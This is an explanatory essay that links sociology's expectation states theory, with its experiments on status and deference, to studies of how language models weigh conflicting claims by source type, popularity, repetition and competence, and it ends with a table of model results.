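# Do language models reproduce human status hierarchies when weighing conflicting claims?

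## How status decides whose answer counts in human groups

Expectation states theory is a sociological theory of why some group members have more say over decisions than others, even when nobody knows who is best at the task. One of the findings behind it comes from *Some consequences of power differences on decisions in B-26 crews* (Torrance, 1954), a study of US Air Force bomber crews. According to a summary of Torrance's work in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971), pilots influenced their crews more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. Pilots had more influence even when they were objectively wrong, and even when the task had nothing to do with flying, such as inventing a story from an ambiguous stimulus.

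Suppose a pilot and a gunner give different answers to a puzzle that is new to both of them, and the gunner is right. The crew will probably still go with the pilot's answer, even though skill at flying has no bearing on the puzzle.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly face a version of the crew's problem. They receive conflicting statements from people, documents and other programs, and they have to produce one answer. Because they learned from text that people wrote, they may have picked up the human habit of ranking speakers. Testing this requires a fairly exact description of that habit.

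### From a difference in rank to an expectation

Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, who had set out an early version of the theory in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States* (1965), asked what air crews had in common with other groups sociologists had observed. In a psychiatric hospital, the administrator of a ward talked more on rounds than the chief resident, who talked more than the other residents. On juries, jurors' sex and occupation were associated with how much they spoke and their chance of becoming foreman. In each case, people valued one state of an attribute above another, such as officer above enlisted man, and inferred from it what its holder could do. Berger and colleagues call an attribute with both properties a status characteristic.

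Some status characteristics lead people to broader conclusions about ability than others. Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980), in *Status Organizing Processes*, give reading ability as an example of a specific status characteristic. People think better of good readers and hold beliefs about how good and bad readers will do at particular tasks. With a diffuse status characteristic, people also believe that those in the valued state have more general ability, such as intelligence. Gender met this definition in the studies they reviewed, where respondents thought men were more intelligent than women and had more mathematical and mechanical skill. Beliefs about particular skills need not all favour the same group, and respondents also thought women were more artistic and literary.

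The definition doesn't require the beliefs to be true or lasting. According to the 1980 review, the theory will no longer apply to sex and race if they stop being status characteristics by 2080.

The performance expectation, a belief about how good someone's future contributions to the task will be, is what matters in a disagreement. Bianchi and Walker (2026), in *Constructing Stability*, describe performance expectations as intuitive hunches, mostly outside awareness, so a navigator can give way to a pilot without thinking "pilots are good at puzzles".

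Berger and colleagues assume that people treat a status difference as relevant to a task unless they already believe that it isn't. In their words, "the burden of proof is on showing that the status characteristic is not relevant". This assumption would explain how a status characteristic carries over from a domain where it means something to one where it doesn't.

Their example of such a belief is a professor and a student playing basketball. Most people assume that academic standing and athletic ability are unrelated, so they infer nothing from the two titles about who is the better player. In the theory, dissociation is an existing belief, or an explicit statement, that a status characteristic is unrelated to the ability a task needs. If the same two people face a task that nobody has beliefs about, there is no dissociation, and people assume the professor will be better at it.

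Two experiments show how easily an irrelevant attribute can gain influence in a group, and how to reduce that influence. In a 1970 study by Berger and colleagues, participants already had scores for a made-up skill called "meaning insight". The experimenters then said that a different task normally paid 25 cents a trial to people with high ability at it and 10 cents to people with low ability. They said they had no time to test for that ability, so they would pay according to the old scores. Although participants could see that this was arbitrary, the old scores still predicted who held out against whom. The 1980 review describes an experiment by Stulac with schoolchildren who had reputations as better or worse readers. Stulac told them that a new task called for four separate abilities, that someone good at one was unlikely to be good at the others, and that reading skill was unrelated to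 any of them. The reputedly better readers then dominated the group much less on a later task.

Put in order, the theory has four steps:

1. Two people working on a task differ on a status characteristic, and the difference becomes something they act on.
2. Unless they have dissociated the characteristic from the ability the task needs, they treat it as relevant (the burden of proof).
3. They fill in the unknown ability to match, expecting more from the person with the higher status and less from the other.
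4. Each then behaves according to their expectation advantage, which is the performance expectation they hold for themselves minus the one they hold for the other person. The larger it is, the more chances to speak they get, the more they contribute, the better others rate what they contribute, and the less they yield in a disagreement.

An expectation advantage belongs to a pair of people. A sergeant has one over a private and lacks one against a captain, with no change in the sergeant. The 1971 theory also predicts only an order: in a disagreement, the person with the higher status will yield less often. It doesn't say how much less, and a tiny difference in the right direction fits it as well as a large one. (Later versions attach numbers to the links.)

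Berger and colleagues limit their theory to groups that meet three conditions. The members must share a task and want to succeed at it. They must believe that the task has right and wrong, or at least better and worse, answers. And they must regard it as legitimate, even necessary, to take someone else's answer if they think it is right. An exam fails the third condition, and a quarrel over musical taste fails the second. Berger and colleagues claim that these scope conditions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Status may or may not organise what people do in other groups, and the theory makes no prediction about them.

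### The standard experiment

The effect of status is hard to isolate in real crews and juries. Pilots may know more than gunners, they talk more, and they can make a gunner's life unpleasant. So Berger's group built a laboratory situation that removed nearly everything except the status difference and the disagreement.

Two participants of the same status sit where they cannot see each other. The experimenter tells each that one of them has a different status, so each concludes that it must be the partner. The experimenter then introduces an ability called "contrast sensitivity", which he or she says is unrelated to artistic or mathematical talent. The ability is invented so that nobody can have prior beliefs about who has it.

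On each trial the participant sees a large rectangle made up of small black and white ones and judges whether black or white covers more area. The designers chose patterns for which people pick white about half the time. Participants, however, hear that every pattern has a correct answer, and they see the scores that people like them usually get. The participant makes a first choice by pressing a button. Lights on a console then appear to show the partner's choice, but the experimenter controls them and on most trials sets them to disagree with the participant's first choice. The participant then makes a final choice. The instructions stress throughout that using a partner's advice is legitimate and necessary, and that only the final choice matters.

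A participant who keeps their first answer after a disagreement has given a stay response. The stay rate, the share of disagreements that end this way, measures resistance to influence. Because the patterns are ambiguous and the disagreements are staged, neither what participants see nor their partner's record gives them a reason to resist one kind of partner more than another. If stay rates differ between groups, the most likely cause is what participants believe about their partners.

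In the first status experiment of this kind, published in 1968, Moore told 45 students at a two-year college that their partner came from a nearby high school, and 40 that their partner came from Stanford. As the theory predicts, students who thought they had more education than their partner were harder to influence than those who thought they had less. Moore also told about half of each group that people from the higher-status school had consistently done better at this task. This made no significant difference. Berger and colleagues read this as support for the burden of proof, reasoning that the students had treated education as relevant before anyone told them it was. That reading is reasonable, but with only 20 to 23 people in each of the four resulting groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

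The Air Force study is larger. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch reported it in 1971 and again in a 1972 journal article, also called *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*. They told 180 staff sergeants that their partner was either a captain or an airman third class. The partner was always said to be from a unit too distant for any direct chain of command, so a sergeant who gave way to a captain was not obeying an order.

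Some sergeants learned only their partner's rank. Others also learned whether the partner had scored above or below them on the Army's general classification test, and the higher-ranking person was always reported to have the higher score. A third group was given all of this information and was also told that people with higher test scores did better at contrast sensitivity.

| What the sergeants learned | Stay rate, partner an airman | Stay rate, partner a captain | Gap |
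|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | .81 | .75 | .06 |
| Rank and a matching test score | .82 | .74 | .08 |
| Rank, a matching score, and a link from score to task | .88 | .74 | .14 |

Every gap has the predicted sign, but the gap in the top row, the only one that isolates the effect of rank, is small. The published averages imply about 38 disagreements per person. Sergeants paired with an airman kept their own answer in 30.7 of these, and even those paired with a captain did so in 28.7, about three-quarters. Given the spread within the groups (standard deviations of 3.6 and 6.8, with 31 and 34 people), this difference of two answers is about one and a half standard errors, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors in the middle row and 4.1 in the bottom row.

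In the condition shown in the bottom row, the experimenters tied a test score to the task, and rank became relevant only because it always matched the score. Part of the .14 is therefore a response to apparent evidence about ability, not just to status. No group faced a partner of equal rank, so it is unclear whether the captains lowered the stay rate or the airmen raised it.

Only the sergeants paired with an airman reacted to the extra information. Berger and colleagues suggest an explanation based on later interviews, in which sergeants doubted that they differed much in ability from younger enlisted men. The test scores may have removed that doubt. This explanation is plausible, but Berger and colleagues note in the 1980 review that Moore found the opposite pattern, with a stronger effect of the explicit link among low-status participants and not among high-status ones. They conclude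 that the two studies only partly support the idea that status counts for more when people see it as directly connected to the task.

The effect did not always appear. Seashore had white women from a junior college work with partners who differed from them in race, in college, in both or in neither, and found no differences between the conditions. Participants could also see what they had in common with their partners, such as age and sex, and Cohen, Kiker and Kruse suspected that this had outweighed the differences. They ran a new version of the experiment and found that pointing out a shared attribute did weaken the effect. But in later experiments by Webster, a shared attribute unrelated to the task changed nothing.

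Bianchi and Walker found a larger gap in a modern version with 23 trials, 20 of them staged disagreements, and an invented status characteristic. They sorted women students into "S2" and "Q2" types, supposedly by taste in paintings, and showed them examples of S2 people doing well and Q2 people doing badly at an unrelated exercise about surviving on the moon. On the rectangles, students who believed they were the superior type had a stay rate of .754, compared with .486 for those who believed they were the inferior type. This gap of .27 is more than four times the gap that rank alone produced among the sergeants, probably because the students had seen performance records, if only for a different task, whereas the sergeants in the rank-only group had to link rank to ability themselves. Bianchi and Walker also dropped 34 of their 134 participants, some for suspicion and some for not caring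 about the right answer or ignoring the partner. Such exclusions are normal in the field, but they mean that the figures describe people who meet the scope conditions, not people in general.

Groups give more influence to members they expect to perform well, a finding about as well established as any in small-group sociology. Kalkhoff and Thye (2006), in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, a meta-analysis of fifty years of work, treat this link as settled but find that its reported size varies, sometimes widely. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, re-examined 28 studies to see how much the results depend on the version of the experiment, such as whether it runs over video or on a computer. Manago, Mize and Doan (2022) ran three of the standard tasks both in a laboratory and online and got equivalent results, so physical presence seems to matter little.

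### Conflicting claims in front of a language model

A knowledge conflict occurs when a language model receives statements that cannot all be true. For example, software may search the web or a company's files and add the results to the model's input, and two of the documents may contradict each other. A user may insist that the model's answer is wrong. When several models work on a job together, one may receive an answer from another that differs from its own.

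What the model does next depends on its training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. Knowing who defers to whom could help with prediction, so the model could learn that too. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with example answers, ratings of its answers and written rules. They usually want it to follow instructions and be helpful, and they may also have views on which sources it should trust. Either stage could teach the model to rank sources, and post-training could strengthen or weaken a ranking learned in pretraining.

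A model receives only some of the status cues that a person does. Burrill (2018), in *Testing the Strict Dependence Argument*, describes a distinction in the sociological literature between status cues that people state ("I earned a PhD in this area") and cues that they give off, such as accent, posture and tone of voice. A model that reads text gets all the stated cues but loses most of the others, except those that show in spelling and style. The human experiments also limited these cues, since the sergeants knew their partner only by a rank and a row of lights.

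Most of the scope conditions carry over easily to language models. A user's question supplies the task, a factual question has a right answer, and a prompt can make it legitimate to rely on others. Barkett (2026) used such prompts in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, which adapted the standard experiment. Two copies of a model rated film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. The revision prompts, like the original instructions, stressed the value of considering the partner's judgement.

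The condition that participants want to succeed is harder to apply to models. Researchers can interview students afterwards and exclude those who didn't care, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model. Status is also harder to separate from authority. The Air Force team separated them by placing the captain in a distant unit. Models, however, are trained to follow instructions, and Barkett argues that telling a model that a senior partner's judgement should carry significant weight works more as an instruction about how to weigh information than as a social signal. If so, a model that defers to the partner may be following that instruction rather than responding to status.

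The biggest mismatch with the human experiments is that a model has no standing of its own in a group. Expectation advantage is the difference between what is expected of oneself and what is expected of one's partner, so both need a standing. The sergeants already had one, whereas a model has a rank only if somebody writes it into the prompt. The human design still fits reasonably well when a model gives an answer and is then shown a partner's answer, and one can count how often the model moves towards the partner's answer (its deference rate). But a model given two contradictory documents is closer to a judge than to a party to the disagreement.

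People also respond to status when they judge others' work. The 1980 review cites an experiment by Goldberg in which college women rated the same scientific article higher when it carried a man's name than when it carried a woman's. In another, by Landy and Sigall, readers gave an essay better marks when the attached photograph showed an attractive author, and the photograph made more difference to a poor essay than to a good one. These readers had no first answer to defend and no partner to yield to, so a stay rate does not apply to them, or to a model choosing between documents. For such a model, we can instead measure source preference, which is how much its probability of choosing an answer changes when named sources are attached to the same conflicting statements.

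## From a status cue to a weight on a claim

In 1977 Berger, Fisek, Norman and Zelditch published a version of expectation states theory that predicts how often people will yield in a disagreement, not just who will yield less. Because a title can deserve some weight, we need numbers to judge whether a language model gives too much weight to a professor's title. Probability theory gives the weight that status deserves, and the 1977 model describes the weight people give it.

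### From rank to expectation

Suppose a staff sergeant is paired with an airman. Neither knows who is better at contrast sensitivity, and they differ only in rank. The 1977 model represents the sergeant's inference as a path with four links: the sergeant has the higher rank, higher rank goes with greater general ability, greater general ability goes with being good at contrast sensitivity, and being good at it goes with right answers. A path with five links reaches the same conclusion through the airman's rank. It also starts with the sergeant's higher rank, which is the opposite of lower rank. Lower rank goes with less general ability, less general ability with being bad at the task, and being bad at the task with wrong answers. Both paths count in the sergeant's favour and, with the signs reversed, against the airman. Balkwell (1990), in *Status Characteristics & Social Interaction*, compares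 the length of a path to the number of steps in a chain of reasoning.

Longer paths weigh less. Fisek, Norman and Nelson-Kilger proposed a formula for the weights in 1992, which Burrill uses:

f(i) = 1 − exp(−2.618^(2 − i))

Here i is the number of links in a path and f(i) is the path's strength, between 0 and 1. For four links, 2.618 to the power of −2 is .146, and 1 − exp(−.146) gives a strength of .136. For five links, the strength is .054. If the two men had known their scores on contrast sensitivity itself, the paths would have had only two and three links, with strengths of .632 and .317. Few experiments have tested whether shorter paths matter more. Berger and colleagues cite one by Kervin in which a difference in ability at the task itself produced a bigger difference in influence than a characteristic only indirectly related to it.

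Paths with the same sign combine as follows:

1 − (1 − .136) × (1 − .054) = .183

The same rule gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens, and it makes each added cue count for less than it would alone. The performance expectation is .183 for the sergeant and −.183 for the airman, so the sergeant's expectation advantage is .366. If the sergeant also had more education than the airman, the advantage would rise to .664, which is less than double.

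When cues conflict, the model totals the positive and negative ones separately and then adds the two totals. Some sociologists have argued instead for "balancing", in which people simplify by ignoring a cue that doesn't fit the others. Webster and Driskell tested this in 1978 with race as the diffuse status characteristic. Participants who were told only that they had done worse than their partner on two tests of ability had a stay rate of .51. Those who were told the same but belonged to the higher-status race had a stay rate of .58, so race still counted. Balkwell fitted both accounts to these data and could reject balancing (p = .03) but not adding (p = .61). This is a weak test, with three conditions and two free parameters, but a larger experiment by Zelditch and colleagues also favors adding.

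### From expectation to stay rate

The last step is a straight line:

P(S) = m + q × (expectation advantage)

P(S) is the predicted stay rate. The parameter m is the stay rate of someone who expects as much of their partner as of themselves, and q is how strongly expectations affect the rate. In the Air Force study, sergeants who knew only their partner's rank had a stay rate of .81 with an airman, where their advantage was .366, and .75 with a captain, where it was −.366. The midpoint of the two rates is m, .78. Dividing the .06 difference in stay rates by the .732 difference in advantage gives a q of about .08.

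Two parameters will fit any two observations exactly, so this fit is no evidence for the model. The value of q also depends on the path weights. Walker (1999), in *A Program for Calculating P(S) in Complex, Asymmetric Status Structures*, published code for three sets of them: the original 1977 estimates, the set that Balkwell worked out in 1990, and the 1992 formula. For a single diffuse cue, they give these results:

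| Path weights | Four links | Five links | Expectation advantage | q for the Air Force study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 estimates | .177 | .063 | .457 | .066 |
| 1990 set | .150 | .050 | .385 | .078 |
| 1992 formula | .136 | .054 | .366 | .082 |

A real test of the model needs more conditions than parameters. A 1973 experiment by Freese and Cohen had six conditions, and Balkwell's predictions come within .016 of the observed stay rates. But Balkwell had first swapped two pairs of figures in the published table, believing that they were printed the wrong way round. There are decent grounds for the swap, since a near-replication got a gap close to the swapped figure, but the model does not fit the figures as printed. It also fails to fit the fifteen conditions from experiments by Hembroff, Martin and Sell. The fit became acceptable only after Balkwell left out seven of them, on the conjecture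 that participants had found their test scores too inconsistent to believe. The adding rule is a fair summary of the evidence, but it fits these experiments only after an analyst sympathetic to it altered or excluded some of the data.

Estimates of m and q also vary between experiments. Kalkhoff and Thye pooled 26 experiments and found that differences the theory treats as unimportant affected the results. Across the 28 studies in Thye and Kalkhoff's 2009 update, m ranges from .50 to .79 (median .63) and q from .005 to .220 (median .095). The Air Force study has the highest m. Its q is .060, lower than the .082 calculated above, probably because Thye and Kalkhoff fitted the data from all 180 sergeants, including those who had learned test scores, and perhaps because they used different path weights.

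With an advantage of .366, the smallest q implies a gap of .004 between the stay rates of high-status and low-status participants, and the largest implies a gap of .16. Some of this spread is noise, since the smallest estimate comes from only 43 people. But q was about .04 higher in video versions of the experiment than in the original set-up and about .05 lower in a computer version, and Thye and Kalkhoff still found significant differences after allowing for this. They also mention an experiment by Foschi that they had to leave out, in which participants with little accountability had a q of around .30. So there is no single human value to compare a language model with, and a fair comparison would need people who did the same task under the same instructions.

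### What a title deserves

Suppose two sources give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. They make their mistakes independently, and before they spoke neither answer was more likely than the other. Let r1 and r2 be their reliabilities, meaning the probability that each gives the right answer to a question of this kind. For the first claim to be true, the first source must be right and the second wrong, which has probability r1 × (1 − r2). For the second claim to be true it must be the other way round. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds for the first claim:

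odds = (r1 / (1 − r1)) ÷ (r2 / (1 − r2))

If professors get such questions right 75% of the time and students 60%, and we know nothing about the two sources except their titles, the odds that the professor is right are 3 divided by 1.5, or 2 to 1. Someone who has to pick one answer should pick the professor's every time, because it is right in two-thirds of such disagreements. So a model that always sides with the professor may be making good use of the only evidence it has, and isn't necessarily biased towards status.

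Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that under the same assumptions, a group is most likely to be right if it weights each vote by the logarithm of r / (1 − r). The professor's vote then gets a weight of 1.10 and each student's gets .41, so one professor outweighs two students who agree, but not three. A source with a reliability of .50 gets no weight. The independence assumption matters a lot here, because three students who copied from one another should count as one.

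A model that has already answered can treat its own answer as one of the conflicting claims. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) builds a test on this idea, in which a source contradicts the model and states its own reliability. The model should switch only if that reliability exceeds the probability it gave its first answer, regardless of the source's prestige. For example, a model that is 70% sure should keep its answer if the source is right 65% of the time and switch if the source is right 80% of the time.

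Now suppose we know that the professor and the student are both right 80% of the time on this kind of question. The odds are 4 divided by 4, or even. The title was useful only as a clue to reliability, so it should add nothing once we know the reliability. Any weight the title still carries is the residual status effect. If a model puts 60% on the professor's claim here, it is treating the professor as right 86% of the time instead of 80%.

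The 1977 model implies that people will show a residual status effect. If both people have high ability at the task and the title still has its paths of four and five links, the professor's expectation advantage falls from .37 to .25. Berger and colleagues report a similar result from an experiment by Zelditch and colleagues, in which a difference in task ability had less effect on influence when the less able person had more education. In the theory, only dissociation removes all of the title's weight.

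Such an effect isn't always irrational, because a test score is only an estimate of someone's reliability. Suppose the professor and the student each got 8 out of 10 on a test, and we also know that professors average 75% and students 60%. If we give that background knowledge as much weight as ten more questions, we estimate their reliability at .775 and .70, and when they disagree the odds still favour the professor by about 1.5 to 1. If they each got 80 out of 100, the odds fall to 1.09 to 1. A residual status effect therefore shows up clearly only if the model is given the sources' actual reliability, or a record long enough to outweigh the information in their titles.

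The effect reduces accuracy when the higher-status source is less reliable, as when a model prefers a professor who is right 70% of the time to a student who is right 80% of the time. When both sources are equally reliable, always siding with the professor loses no accuracy.

Language models can also misjudge a source that has no title. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave versions of Qwen and Gemma, two families of open-weight models, hints from a source with a stated accuracy between 0% and 100%. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so a hint from a source with 25% accuracy is useless, and a hint from a less accurate source is a reason to move away from its answer. On average, both models still moved towards the answers hinted by such sources. If a test used only titled sources, researchers could mistake this general credulity for respect for titles.

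A model can also err in the other direction. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) has a model judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. A simulated reporter draws another chip and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know that figure. The report is worth at most the natural logarithm of .80 / .20, which is 1.39. A model that doesn't assess the reporter in effect assigns a reliability of .50, so the report counts for nothing. If a model did this to students but not to professors, it would ignore students' reports without ever judging students unreliable.

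### When the average is accurate

According to theories of statistical discrimination in hiring, employers fall back on group averages because they don't know enough about the individual. Correll and Benard (2006), in *Biased estimators?*, compare these theories with status theories and conclude that they differ mainly in mechanism, since the bias is informational in statistical theories and cognitive in status theories. They find that research has generally supported the status theories better. If the distinction carries over to language models, telling a model how reliable the sources are should remove a preference that comes from missing information, but not one that comes from how the model handles information.

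Mistaken beliefs can be hard to distinguish from a status effect. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) shows that researchers who overlook such beliefs will misread their effects as taste-based discrimination, in which people treat a group worse for reasons other than what they believe about its abilities. A model might likewise favour professors by 10 to 1 instead of 2 to 1 because it has learned the wrong figures about them. Better figures would correct that error but not a residual status effect.

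The hard case is an accurate group average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that men get a certain kind of mechanical question right 70% of the time and women 65%. When a man and a woman disagree and the model has no other information about them, the odds for his claim are 1.26 to 1. Always choosing his claim gives the right answer 56% of the time, 6 percentage points better than a coin toss. It also means rejecting her claim every time, although she is right in the other 44% of cases and may be much better at these questions than most men.

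The benchmark counts errors but doesn't measure who bears them or what produced the average. *Field Experiments on Discrimination* points out that a stereotype can make itself true. Talented girls may become discouraged if people assume girls are bad at maths, and teachers may invest less in students they expect to do badly. An accurate average may then result from earlier discrimination. A model that acts on that average could help keep it accurate, for instance if people whose answers never prevail stop offering them.

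On the other hand, a model that ignores accurate information will give its users some avoidable wrong answers. The objection to using group averages is also weaker for groups that people have to show some skill to join, such as certified mechanics, than it is for gender.

In this example, ignoring gender lowers the model's accuracy by 6 percentage points whenever a man and a woman disagree. The loss shrinks as the model has more information about the two people, and it disappears once that information includes how reliable each of them is, because gender then can't improve the answer. Probability theory can be used to calculate this loss, but not to settle how much accuracy is worth giving up for fairness.

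## How models rank governments, newspapers and private persons

When a model has no information about two sources except their type, its choice between them has to depend on what it learned in training about governments, newspapers and private persons. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the type of source affects which claim a model picks, by giving 13 models contradictory claims about invented people, buildings and organisations, attributed to invented sources. The models came from four open-weight families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) released in 2024 and 2025, so they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

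### Two tables about Sarah Kim

The fictional entities come from NeoQA, an existing dataset. Schuster and colleagues changed one attribute of an entity at a time, such as moving a date by up to a year, changing a number by up to 20% or replacing a profession with another plausible one. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Because the entities are fictional, no model could have learned the right answers in training. Without sources, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

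There were four types of source: government agencies, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights; newspapers, whose names combined common American titles with fictional places; private persons with common first and last names; and social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505. In one prompt, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim. They agree on everything from her profession to her hair colour, except that one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The heading of each table names its source. The model has to answer A or B, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each letter. They then calculate:

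source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

Here P(A) is the probability of the letter A divided by the combined probability of A and B. Subtracting the value of P(A) without sources removes any bias towards a date or letter that is unrelated to the sources. A positive result means A's source helps A's claim more than B's source helps B's claim. The researchers show every pair in both orders and average the results.

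The probabilities in this example are invented. Without sources, a model gives A a probability of .54 and B .36, so P(A) is .54 / .90, or .60. When the researchers attribute table A to the registry and table B to a social media user, P(A) rises to .69, a source preference of 9 points. This model favours whichever table comes first, so when the researchers put the registry's table second, its date gets only .40 without sources and .50 with them, a preference of 10 points. The average is 9.5 points in the registry's favour.

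The sources multiplied the odds by 1.5 in both orders. If position bias had already given the model a .95 probability of choosing the first table, the same factor would have added less than 2 percentage points. A strong position bias can therefore hide a source preference. Schuster and colleagues found weaker source preferences in models with more position bias (a rank correlation of −.4), and they consider their estimates conservative for this reason.

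### A consistent ranking

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one with the heading "No source available". Their preferences between types of source were also transitive. For example, a model that preferred agencies to newspapers and newspapers to private persons also preferred agencies to private persons. If the six pairings of the four types were decided at random, the preferences would be transitive three times in eight, so transitivity in a single model is little evidence of a consistent ranking, but it is very unlikely to occur in all 13 by chance.

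The models also largely agreed with one another. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was .74, equivalent to an average rank correlation of .72 between pairs of models. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both institutional types above both individual types, compared with about two expected by chance. However, the models are not independent, since they belong to four families and probably learned from much of the same web text. The combined ranking puts government first and newspapers second, with private persons and social media users at the bottom. It stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer labels, reworded the instructions or drew less attention to the sources, although in one version only nine models ranked both institutional types on top.

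A model can rank sources consistently and still favor the higher-ranked ones only slightly. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, having any source mattered far more than having an official one. A government source gained 29.6 points against a table with no source but only 3.4 points against a social media user.

All the models also tended to side with the more popular source. Schuster and colleagues gave some newspapers a circulation of at least 25,000 and others 5,000 or less, and gave some social media users at least 1,000 followers and others fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't just responding to a large number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

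The effect of popularity nearly disappears when the sources are real news sites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that one of 132 news sites had given a particular answer, and recorded how far the model moved from its own answer. Over about 670,000 trials, the size of the move had a rank correlation of .07 with the site's popularity and .03 with its reliability. GPT-5 moved further for the more reliable of two sites 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger and newer models were no better at this.

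These results are compatible with the ones from invented newspapers. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared sources of a single type, and the model already had its own answer. The model also had to recall how popular each site was, whereas Schuster and colleagues printed the circulation next to the newspaper's name. Models seem to respond very little to popularity unless the prompt states it.

Models ranked sources in largely the same way when they could decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the right response when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source. In that case, eight of the 13 models still gave the option an average probability below 10%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest, 59%. When sources were named, every model's preferences were still transitive, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking as before. The ranking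 is therefore not just a product of forcing models to choose, though the evidence for this is weak for models that almost never used the extra option.

### What repetition does to the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next compared a government agency's claim with a conflicting claim from social media users, and gave the users' claim extra support in three ways. The table shows how much each change shifted the average source preference.

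| How the prompt presented the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, with two users named on it | 6.2 points |

Every model favored social media over the government when the social media table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once but named two users, the models still favored the government.

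Under probability theory, two independent users who agree deserve more weight than one, however many tables carry their claim, and a user who repeats a claim deserves no extra weight. The 30.0-point shift for repetition is therefore unjustified, because the second copy contained no new information. The 6.2-point shift for a second user is defensible, since the two users may have copied from each other. Repetition also accounts for most of the apparent majority effect, since the shift grew by only 3.9 points when the second copy came from a different user instead of the same one.

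The models' ranking of sources holds up well when the wording of the prompt changes and poorly when the losing claim appears twice. Even a table without a source beat one with a source if the prompt showed the unsourced table twice. This is consistent with the ranking deciding the answer when the rest of the text is balanced. But the sources kept some influence, because repetition had a larger effect when neither claim had a source.

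The researchers also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but only Llama-3.1-70B returned to its original ranking throughout. Fine-tuning one small model removed most of the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues compare the models' behavior to the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement to be more accurate if they have seen it before, sometimes even when its source is less credible.

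A newer model handled repetition much better in a different test. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, varied who reported a claim and where the report originally came from. With Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2.0 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed them by 5.7. Giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by 58.7, compared with 75.0 in GPT-5.4 and 42.3 in GPT-6 Sol. The effects are in roughly the order that probability theory calls for. But the scenarios stated where each report came from, and the tables about Sarah Kim did not, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to better models and how much to clearer prompts.

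### Status or competence?

Schuster and colleagues matched their agencies to the question, so the ranking may not reflect deference to officials. The source that contradicts a social media user about Sarah Kim's date of birth is a civil registry, whose job includes recording births. The social media user has no stated way of knowing the date. In expectation states theory, the registry's role is closer to a specific status characteristic than to a diffuse one, and its relevance can be explained without the theory's burden-of-proof assumption. A model that sides with the registry may be making a good guess about which source is more reliable.

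A cleaner test of status would have a fisheries ministry contradict Sarah Kim's neighbour about her date of birth, which the ministry has little reason to know. The existing data could also provide a partial test, since they include attributes such as hair colour that a civil registry has little reason to know. If the government's lead were as large for hair colour as for dates of birth, competence could not explain the whole lead. The published rankings average over all the attributes, so they do not show this comparison.

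Most models slightly preferred a newspaper from the same region as the person or building in question, which suggests they take some account of who is likely to know. They also favoured users with more followers, though a large following is weak evidence that someone knows a stranger's date of birth. Academic titles, gender and age, which are closer to the characteristics in the human experiments, had only weak effects. Schuster and colleagues accept that expertise could overturn their ranking. They cite a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

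*AuthorityBench* (2026) treats authority as a publisher's influence or recognition, whatever the content, and separates it from accuracy. If models respond to authority in this sense, a famous source should keep its advantage on topics outside its field, but it should lose that advantage if they respond to competence.

Experiments with real names mostly support the competence explanation. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with essentially the same content but different source labels, and asked which was better. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons on health and medicine, but in only 19% on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The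 Best Buy result resembles dissociation, because a reputation for selling electronics gave the shop no advantage in groceries.

For papers in computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a conference on machine translation. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded to perceived prestige, or may not have known some of the specialist venues.

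They also replaced the sources' names with credentials. All the models preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Follower counts had mixed effects, and some models preferred news sources with fewer followers. So the advantage of popularity that Schuster and colleagues found in all 13 models they tested may depend on the task.

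If models rank sources by competence, they should also use competence when a prompt states it. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues had two sources disagree, one of which had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8, and then swapped the records. The researchers don't count either choice as correct, but when nothing else separates the sources, the one with the better record is more likely to be right. A model that relied on competence would therefore reverse every choice after the swap, a change of 100 points.

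| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
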